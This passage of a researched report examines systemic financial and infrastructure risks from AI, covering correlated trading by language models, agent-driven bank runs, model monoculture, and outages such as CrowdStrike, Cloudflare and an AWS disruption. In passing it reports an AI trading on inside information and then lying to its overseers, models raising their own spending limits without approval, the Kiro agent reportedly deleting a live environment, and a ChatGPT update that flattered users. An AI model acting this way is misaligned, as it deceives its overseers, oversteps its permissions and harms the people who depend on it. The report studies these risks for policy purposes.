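In the other example, Hansen and Lee changed the colours used for good and bad news. Using green for good news and red for bad barely changed the average results. When they reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, Nova Pro mostly handled the change, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved as before. A market made up only of Claude 3.5 would have moved the wrong way, whereas in a market with all four, the other models could have traded against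 it.

Hansen and Lee suggest that better models may partly remove this risk, but newer work casts doubt on this. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put language models of varying ability into a simulated market and found that the more capable ones behaved more alike. Adding more of these models reduced the risk to the market when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a liability when they all relied on the same misinformation. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain. In the formula's terms, r rises with ability, so adding traders cannot reduce the risk as far.

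Other replications give reason to doubt that language models trade rationally. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, recreated a 1988 experiment in which people bid an asset's price far above its value. Their AI agents expected recent price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. Changing the prompts made the bubbles larger or smaller. By contrast, AI traders kept prices close to the asset's true value in a 2025 experiment by Henning and colleagues, cited by Hansen and Lee.

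AI agents also had trouble in an even simpler market. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that when ordinary people trade by calling out bids and offers, they soon find the price at which supply matches demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that when the experiment was repeated with AI agents, their markets did not get as close to this price as human markets do.

The disagreements are less surprising given that the experiments test different skills. In Hansen and Lee's task, the model has the exact odds and can calculate its answer, which language models do well. In the bubble experiments, it has to guess what others will pay, and text written by people contains many bad guesses about that. Results from one task are therefore a poor guide to the other, and real trading involves both.

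### From simulated markets to real ones

None of these markets has the features that turned past sell-offs into crises. Hansen and Lee stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market. Their traders take turns, trade one unit at a time and have no debts. No lender can force a sale, so a fire sale cannot start. We can learn something about r from these experiments, but very little about what happens to prices and banks when r is high.

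Yang notes that the collusion result concerns how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. Trial-and-error learning needs many rounds of the same game, but real markets change as companies fail, rules shift and rivals replace their software. Trading firms may also choose methods that explore more than basic Q-learning. The simulation shows that collusion without communication is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it is in real markets.

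There is little evidence from live trading, partly because firms have been cautious. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites industry evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She adds that this could change quickly. Using AI for research still carries some risk, because if analysts at many firms ask the same model which shares look overpriced, their orders may be correlated even though people place them.

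The closest real precedent, which involved no AI failure, came in August 2007. Danielsson recounts that investment funds running the same mathematical strategies unwound their positions together. No fund could see how many others held the same trades. The episode supports the general worry about similar strategies, but it doesn't show that language models would be more alike than the funds were.

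Danielsson believes that people differ more than models do and so make markets steadier. But in Hansen and Lee's study, the professionals ignored their private information in around 20% of decisions, and the models in no more than 9%. People bring more varied opinions to a market, but they also copy each other more. Which effect matters more depends on how many models are in use and how different they are, and nobody has measured that in a real market. To measure it, regulators would need to know which model was behind each order, and account-level records, like those from the flash crash, don't show what advised an account's owner.

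### Central bankers and proposals for a halt

Central bankers treat the risk as serious but unproven. Cook (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in the speech *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability.

Her colleague Michael Barr puts more weight on the dangers. In February 2025 he warned that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). He gave a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. CNA reported him saying that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, and that regulators need to guard against "collusion, market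 manipulation, or trading strategies that result in significant market volatility". The Brazilian outlet TNOnline reported that he attributed the herding risk to similar models synchronising their trades and said that algorithms could collude without explicit instructions.

The experiments support parts of this. Ross and colleagues found the kind of synchronised behaviour that Barr describes, and Dou and colleagues found collusion without instructions, although in much simpler programs than today's language models. Colluding by holding back orders is not the same as manipulating a market by deceiving other traders. The nearest evidence of manipulation is a 2024 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, which Danielsson cites. They told an AI system to obey securities law and maximise profits, and it traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

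Breeden has come closest to proposing a remedy. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank of England is exploring such measures with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In their joint project, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The aims listed on the project's poster include finding out what makes the models act alike and how they behave under stress.

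Unlike a kill switch, a circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, so it needs no information about who is using AI. But it leaves r unchanged. If trading resumes and the same models read the same news, they will place the same orders again, unless the firms' staff have used the pause to notice a fault and overrule the model.

A kill switch would remove the faulty systems and let everyone else keep trading. Regulators would first have to identify which orders came from those systems and correctly establish that they were faulty, since selling that looks like a malfunction may be a sensible response to bad news. Switching off a widely used model would also stop its buying as well as its selling. If AI agents had become the main buyers as well as the main sellers, prices could fall further after the shutdown than before it.

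## The run on Silicon Valley Bank and agents that move deposits

Exchanges can halt trading in shares, but a bank's customers expect to withdraw their money whenever they like. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California withdrew over $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the state regulator closed the bank the next morning. People decided to withdraw, many after hearing from people they knew, and alarm passed quickly from private conversations into the financial system. AI did not cause this run, but AI agents could make such alarm spread even faster.

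### From a bond sale to a closed bank

More than half of SVB's deposits came from young companies backed by venture capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers raised money and deposited it. SVB put much of this money into mortgage bonds, most of which had ten years or more to run. The bonds were very likely to pay out in full, but existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new ones pay more. The bonds that SVB planned to keep had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in rates cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and SVB had been removing the hedges that would have offset some of the loss.

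Accounting rules let SVB keep recording these bonds at cost. The losses were public, and they would have disappeared if SVB had held the bonds until they matured. But the Fed economists Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende point out that withdrawals can turn such losses into a bank failure by forcing the bank to sell.

SVB's depositors had more reason than most to withdraw. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American deposits only up to $250,000, and about 94% of the money at SVB was uninsured, compared with an average of 41% at large banks. The money also belonged to relatively few customers. According to Banking Dive's report on an FDIC study of May 2026, depositors with about $49 million or more held 39% of it.

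On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day, Silvergate, a smaller bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it would shut down. On Thursday, several venture capital firms emailed and texted their companies, advising them to withdraw their money (Financial History, 2023). Investors were also discussing the bank in public. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that tweets containing the bank's stock ticker jumped at around 9 a.m. Eastern time, about two and a half hours before tweets that used its name.

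The $40 billion in withdrawals averaged more than $1 million a second over a ten-hour day. That evening and the next morning, SVB told its supervisors that it expected to lose over $100 billion more in deposits on Friday. It didn't have enough cash to pay depositors or enough collateral to borrow the rest, so California regulators closed it and put the FDIC in charge.

The run had already spread to other banks. Customers of Signature Bank in New York withdrew 20% of its deposits within hours on Friday, and regulators closed it on Sunday. First Republic, in San Francisco, lost 57% of its deposits within about two weeks. These banks failed because depositors were looking for other banks with large uninsured deposits or customers like SVB's, not because SVB had defaulted on debts to them. The banks therefore had a common exposure, but the episode was also partly a cascade, because SVB's failure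 drew attention to that exposure.

On Sunday 12 March, the authorities announced that the FDIC would protect every deposit at SVB and Signature, including those above the insurance limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the estimated cost at $16.7 billion, which uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost. The Fed also offered banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, which it valued at par (their face value) rather than at the market price (MUFG, *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). These measures calmed most banks but did not save First Republic, which the FDIC later took over and sold to JPMorgan Chase. Some harm also reached the wider economy, where lending conditions tightened and people began to worry about a recession (Rosengren and Comati, *Failure of SVB Oversight*, 2026).

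### How much social media contributed

In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed SVB's managers for failing to control their risks and its own supervisors for responding too weakly. It also said that social media and the close ties among SVB's customers appear to have fuelled the run, but this was not a main finding because the review only covered events up to 8 March, the day before most of the messages.

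In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tried to measure Twitter's effect on the run. They compared banks by how much Twitter users had discussed them before the run, so the run could not have caused the differences in discussion. Banks that had been discussed heavily lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. More discussion also predicted larger deposit outflows at banks that already had the usual weaknesses, which suggests that Twitter amplified existing problems rather than creating new ones.

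The size of the effect is uncertain. In a June 2023 draft by Cookson and colleagues, banks in the top third for exposure lost 6.6 points more, so the estimate depends on how one compares the banks. Most of the evidence also concerns share prices, and heavily discussed banks may have differed from others in ways that nobody measured. Surprisingly, bursts of tweets, especially widely shared ones, predicted share price losses over the following hours whether or not their tone was negative. If that is right, a bank that answers a rumour may make things worse by drawing more attention to it.

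The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) questions how much technology mattered. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and their run on Continental Illinois in 1984 drained 30% of the bank's funding in ten days. Smartphones and online banking may have saved smaller depositors a few hours to a day or two. In the paper's account, the 2023 runs were unusual because the depositors were so similar and well connected. SVB's customers shared investors and talked to each other, and many of Signature's were crypto firms used to paying each other instantly.

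An AI agent can't send a wire transfer much faster than a corporate treasurer can, but it removes the time that people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. If thousands of depositors use the same agent, they may withdraw their money together, as SVB's customers did, even if they never communicate with each other.

### Why each depositor may be right to run

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 15 in cash, along with bonds that will pay 90 if it keeps them but would fetch only 72 in a quick sale. If nobody panics, the bank has 105 and can pay everyone. If everyone withdraws at once, it can raise only 87, and the people at the back of the queue get nothing.

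A depositor with a balance of 100 has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a run has probability p, and staying earns 1 in interest if there is no run. In a run, a depositor who stays gets nothing, while one who tries to withdraw has an 87% chance of getting all 100. Staying is then worth 101(1 − p) on average, and trying to withdraw is worth 100(1 − p) + 87p. Trying to withdraw is better when 87p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/88, or about 1.1%.

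So a depositor who is 98% sure there will be no run should still leave. In practice, people at the back of the queue usually recover part of their money later. This raises the probability of a run at which leaving makes sense, but it can stay low enough for a rumour to matter. In their slides, Cookson and colleagues call a run a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" with two stable outcomes. Depositors stay if they expect others to stay and leave if they expect others to leave, even though the bank is the same in both cases.

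### The same withdrawals in ten days or one minute

Speed matters because a bank needs time to raise cash. Suppose the bank has 15 in cash and can raise another 5 a day by borrowing against its bonds or selling them carefully, and that customers want to withdraw 40 in total. If they take out 4 a day, the bank's cash rises by 1 a day and nobody has to wait. The bank can survive any steady withdrawal that takes at least five days, because by then it has raised enough to pay out 15 + 5 × 5 = 40.

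Now suppose ten AI agents each manage 4 of those customers' money, and every agent follows the rule "move the money if the bank's share price falls by 10%". When the price falls that far, the bank receives withdrawal requests for 40 within a minute. It pays out 15 and fails, although it could have raised the other 25 by the following week.

The bank would be safer if the agents had different thresholds. If the first agent moved at a 5% fall in the share price, the second at 10%, the third at 15% and so on, a 10% fall would trigger withdrawals of only 8, which the bank could pay from cash. But if news of those withdrawals lowered the share price by another 5%, the third agent would move too, and then perhaps the fourth. Varying the thresholds would therefore replace a common-cause failure with a possible cascade, which would be slower and which somebody might interrupt.

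*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related problem, in which investors could withdraw from a mutual fund. Q-learning programs, like those in the collusion experiments, all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive without them. Defaults during training had biased them towards caution, which this time left all of them worse off.

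Language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, where theory allows either a run or no run, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. This counts against the idea that agents built on the same model must all act alike. The result may not apply to commercial products, because a developer could build the same withdrawal threshold into every customer's agent, which would leave little room for their behaviour to differ.

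### What banks report and what Barr forecasts

In Milan in November 2026, Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of SVB, raised two concerns about AI agents. Only the first is about something already happening. Infobae reports him saying that large banks encounter agents trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks can't verify whether an agent is genuine or whether the customer has consented. He did not name the banks or say how often this happens. A bank dealing with such an agent risks either refusing a customer's legitimate request or helping a thief.

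Barr's second concern is that an agent could notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move a customer's money immediately, without waiting for an order. If many customers used similar agents, he said, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. No bank run is known to have involved agents.

There are signs of demand for these agents. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* describes an event where an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore said that financial institutions' clients now ask "where are your agents, so they can talk to my agents". BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten* cites a count of over 138 million payments that AI systems have triggered through one cryptocurrency protocol. But most were tiny payments for things like computing power, so they are weak evidence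 of whether people will let an agent move their savings.

### False information as a trigger

An agent that reacts within seconds may react to false information. On 22 May 2023, a Twitter account posing as a Bloomberg news feed helped spread a fake picture, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The Dow Jones index fell about 80 points, or roughly 0.25%, in four minutes and recovered in about three more.

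A false headline moved prices much further on 7 April 2025, when investors were desperate for news about American tariffs. Social media accounts and then major news outlets reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, and at the height of the rumour it was up 3.4%. The White House called the report false, and most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour. The headline seems to have come from people misunderstanding a television interview, not from AI. (Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later.)

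Share prices could recover because the facts were easy to check and did not depend on what traders believed. A rumour about a bank is more dangerous, because withdrawals can make it true. Even a correction issued within minutes would come too late if depositors had already emptied the bank.

The campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tested such rumours in Britain in early 2025. They used AI to write false stories and jokes suggesting that a bank's customers might lose their money, and showed this material to 500 bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The groups estimated that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

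That estimate is probably much too high. It multiplies people's stated intentions by average balances and the assumed reach of the adverts, but saying you would move your money is easier than opening an account elsewhere. It also fits badly with the events of 2023, when fully insured households generally kept their money where it was, according to the FDIC (2026). The experiment does show that AI can write a convincing bank rumour cheaply. An agent with permission to move money could also narrow the gap between what people say and what they do.

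### Safeguards against a faster run

Deposit insurance has the best record, because depositors who are sure of being repaid have no reason to rush to withdraw. But it does much less to stop agents from chasing higher interest rates, the other behaviour that Barr described. Insured deposits can leave for a better rate as freely as uninsured ones, so a bank could lose deposits very quickly without a panic. Even the full guarantee in 2023 did not keep money at SVB. According to the FDIC study, 50% of the deposits held on 6 March left the bank, about twice what left on 9 March, and much of the difference probably left after the bank reopened under the guarantee. By then the FDIC guaranteed the payments, so the withdrawals no longer endangered anyone.

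Limits on transfers slow a run. In the example, if each customer could move only 20% of their balance a day, the withdrawal of 40 would take five days, and the bank would just survive. But a limit also gives cautious people a reason to act early, as China's circuit breaker did. If the owners of the other 60 also moved 20% a day, withdrawals would reach 20 a day and the bank would run out of cash after the first day. Companies that need to pay wages would also need exemptions, and the customers who ran on SVB were companies.

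Barr wants strict authentication and explicit consent for each action that an agent takes. Customers would again have a chance to hesitate, and an agent could not move their money in response to a false headline while they slept. These requirements would help less in a real panic, when a customer who gets the alert "Your bank may be failing. Move your money?" is likely to approve the transfer at once.

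The bank also has to enforce such rules itself, because a limit offers little protection if the agent can change it. BTC-Echo describes tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval.

Central banks could also lend at any hour. SVB's run peaked on a Thursday, and after regulators closed the bank on Friday, officials had a weekend to arrange the guarantee. They would not have that time if agents moved deposits through payment systems that never close. Lending around the clock would help only if banks had pledged their bonds in advance, and how the central bank values those bonds matters as much as when it lends. If it lent the full market value of the bonds in the example, the bank could raise 87, too little to repay everyone. Lending at face value, as the Fed did in 2023, would raise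 105 and remove the reason to run, but the central bank would then have lent more than the bonds could be sold for.

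## The CrowdStrike outage and the risk of shared AI models

On 19 July 2024, millions of Windows computers crashed within about an hour and a half because they had all received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American security company. Unlike withdrawals in a bank run, one crash did not cause another.

The CrowdStrike outage is relevant to AI because many organisations now rely on a few AI models, much as they relied on CrowdStrike. No AI system failed in the outage. CrowdStrike's software uses AI models to detect attacks, but the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the faulty file as separate from those models.

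### How one file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on its customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for, so it can recognise new attacks without a new version of the program.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, each of which Falcon would compare with a value from the computer. By mistake, Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mistake because they used the wildcard too.

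One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a specific entry in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program, which was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, approved the pattern. On customers' machines, Falcon supplied only 20, so when it looked for the 21st, it tried to read an invalid part of the computer's memory.

This error would usually crash only the program it occurred in. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid memory access crashes the whole computer. Security companies use the kernel because it lets their software monitor everything on the machine and start before any malicious program does.

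CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that already had the file usually crashed again before they could download a corrected one, because Falcon loads early when Windows starts. Staff had to start each of these computers in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed.

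CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is a normal level. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they probably make the repair look faster than it was.

A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it might have broken 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. But a customer who waits for a new pattern is exposed to the attack it describes.

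### From crashed computers to cancelled flights

The outage affected over 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft figure repeated in Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows computers. The effects were disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run essential services. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the sectors affected.

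Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent operations and appointments that day. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. Alaska's state police warned that emergency call centres were not working properly in much of the state. The London Stock Exchange's news service stopped publishing company announcements, but share trading continued.

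The crashes were a common-cause failure, and cascades followed. Delta Air Lines is the clearest example. After its computers restarted, its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so aircraft stood idle for lack of assigned crews. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main US rivals recovered within two or three days. They had suffered the same initial failure, but Delta depended more heavily on its crew-scheduling software.

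Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10–20% of that. The estimate comes from a model rather than from company accounts, and it leaves out smaller firms, public services and everyone outside the United States. Delta put its own losses at $500 million.

Cecchetti and colleagues treat the outage as an example of a service with few substitutes, but that is only part of the explanation. Even if a hospital had hired another security company the same morning, its computers would still not have started. But Mac and Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software did not crash, so organisations that used a mixture of operating systems kept some of their machines running.

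### When many firms use one algorithm

An AI model can also stop working, but it can instead keep running and give wrong answers, which are harder to notice than a crash. For example, a wrongly rejected loan application looks like any other rejection.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when firms use the same algorithm to choose between applicants for jobs or loans, their decisions can be worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. This can happen without the unexpected shocks that people usually worry about with monoculture, such as a disease that destroys a whole region's crop.

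In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Suppose the pool has three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's interviewers rank them correctly 70% of the time and exactly backwards the rest of the time, independently of the other firm. An algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time.

If both firms rely on interviewers, the best candidate gets a job 91% of the time, because only one firm needs to have the right ranking. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 80%, because neither firm can correct the other's mistake. The average combined value of the two hires drops from 10.26 to 10.

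Each firm would still choose the algorithm. Switching to it raises a firm's average result from 5.13 to 5.82 if its rival uses interviewers, and from 4.82 to 5 if its rival already uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and each firm's average falls from 5.13 to 5.

The loss in this example is small, and there is some reason to think it stays small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But some people can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), someone who applies to several firms that use similar models may in effect get only one try.

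### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Firms could try to avoid this problem by buying models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public ranking run by Stanford University, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions from a similar ranking on Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong.

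On HELM, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 13%. (The random rate is lower there because most questions had ten options rather than four.)

Using different suppliers made little difference. When two models of average accuracy were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies, which fits what Ross and colleagues found in simulated markets.

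One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% had none. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because good recruiters would also all reject people who cannot do the job.

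The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness in the multiple-choice tests. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models appear to fail independently depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline assumes that the HELM models differ only in overall ability, their failures appear independent. The paper warns that this does not prove independence, because the HELM models may be too alike to reveal their shared blind spots.

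The choice of baseline matters less to a bank's customers. If every bank's model fails on the same unusual application, the applicant gets no loan, whether the models share a flaw or the case is hard. But the remedy depends on the cause, because switching to another model can't help with a case that is hard for all of them.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions and estimated from the other models how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similarly the models wrote, using a file-compression program that saves more space on two texts compressed together when the texts share patterns.

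Pairs of models that wrote differently shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, the average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Comparing how models write would be a better way for a firm to choose a second model than going by brand, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether this makes a system more reliable.

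### How much a second model helps

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which ten AI agents, all using the same model, forecast events. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. By the formula that showed how correlated orders add up, ten such agents are worth

10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

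Different models are less likely to fail together than copies of the same model, but their failures are still not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all five programs came from the same model.

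In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 students separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time AI agents wrote it, and the 48 versions that passed an initial check each went through a million tests. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

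Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. This was a useful gain, but the average would have been below one if the failures had been independent.

Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Switching suppliers cannot remove this cause, because the customer gives every model the same instructions. Banks that ask different models to apply the same unclear rule may all make the same mistake.

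A second supplier is still worth having in case the first goes offline. Its model can take over the work even if it makes the same mistakes and so can't be used to check the first model's answers.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare delivers web pages and blocks attacks for many websites. On 18 November 2025 its network began returning error pages, which disrupted thousands of sites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider (2025).

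The trouble began with a file used by an AI model that scores every request to a website to indicate whether it came from a person or a bot. The file lists about 60 traits, or features, that the model uses for scoring, and Cloudflare refreshes it every few minutes. A change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC filled the list with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The model had not misjudged any requests, but the software that routes traffic crashed because the list exceeded the 200 features for which it had reserved memory.

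At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so Cloudflare's network received good and bad files in turn and kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, and more so when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence. They stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24 and had sent a good one to the whole network by 14:30. Everything was working normally by 17:06.

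Some of Cloudflare's traffic still ran on older software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, as if they were all bots. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away real people. Cloudflare knew about the crashes within minutes because the error pages were obvious. If all its software had given wrong scores instead of crashing, Cloudflare might have taken much longer to notice.

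During the outage, most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not log in, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. This would have made it harder for them to send their traffic by another route.

### Amazon's coding agent

An AI system may have played a more direct part in a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent that writes and runs code, change a system used by customers. According to Reuters, the newspaper said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* attributes this account to four of the newspaper's sources.

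Amazon disputed this account and blamed "user error", meaning someone had set up access permissions wrongly. The company said the event affected only a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 cloud regions (groups of data centres), and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* places the region in mainland China.

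Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said any other tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper reported that Kiro deleted the environment, and Amazon's statement does not deny this but explains why Kiro was able to do it. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but most engineers would probably hesitate to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which brings back some of that human caution.

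The newspaper's sources also described an earlier disruption involving AI tools, but Amazon says that disruption never affected AWS. In March 2026 the Financial Times linked AI tools to serious faults on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that one of these faults kept customers from checking out for six hours. Last Week in AWS notes that Amazon published a rebuttal of the March Financial Times story as well. Public evidence does not settle either dispute.

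Even if the newspaper's account of the December outage is right, the outage was far from systemic because it stopped one minor service in one region. It would be more worrying if thousands of companies gave the same agent equally broad permissions. Any tendency of the agent to delete live systems would then be a shared weakness, like CrowdStrike's faulty file, although the deletions would probably not all happen at once unless an update or a common task triggered them.

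### When sharing a supplier is safer

The best argument for shared suppliers is that they often do the job better than their customers would. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, and few companies could match that on their own. When it failed that month, one team repaired it for everyone, and most customers didn't have to do anything. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, as ThousandEyes notes.

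Whether a shared supplier's greater reliability makes up for all the firms failing together depends on how the harm grows with the number of firms that are down. Suppose ten firms run their own systems, which fail independently on 1% of days each. If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, a shared supplier is better if it fails on fewer than 1% of days. If the harm grows with the square of the number of firms that are down, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much harm as one. The shared supplier is then better only if it fails on fewer than about 0.11% of days, or about a ninth as often as each firm's own system.

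When an outage hits online shops, the harm probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of shops affected, because a customer who can't buy shoes today can buy them tomorrow. The harm probably grows faster for hospitals, because ambulances can take patients elsewhere if one hospital's computers fail, but not if the neighbouring hospitals fail at the same time. A supplier's customers must also take its reliability largely on trust, although EU law now gives financial supervisors some power to inspect the most important suppliers.

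A supplier can repair a failure centrally only if it can reach the broken machines. Cloudflare could replace its bad file because the machines that failed were its own. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster, but the damage was on its customers' computers, so recovery took days. Most companies use the largest AI models over the internet, so the developer can restore an earlier version for everyone, much as Cloudflare replaced its file. Models that run inside customers' own machines, such as cars or medical devices, may take longer to fix, as CrowdStrike's software did.

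The supplier also has to know that something is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company took three days to begin reversing it. That was quick for a fault that produced no error messages, but in three days a lending model with a hidden flaw could reject thousands of good applicants, and an AI agent could make payments that nobody can recover. Restoring an earlier version also requires working computers, so it doesn't help if a fire or an attack has damaged the data centre.

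## Data centres in the Gulf and Virginia

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, and Amazon later admitted that it could not recover some of its customers' data. In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia abruptly switched to backup power and left the local grid with more electricity than it needed. No AI system failed in either case, but AI models run in data centres like these. The incidents show that outside events can damage data centres and that data centres can disrupt the systems around them.

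### The strikes of March 2026

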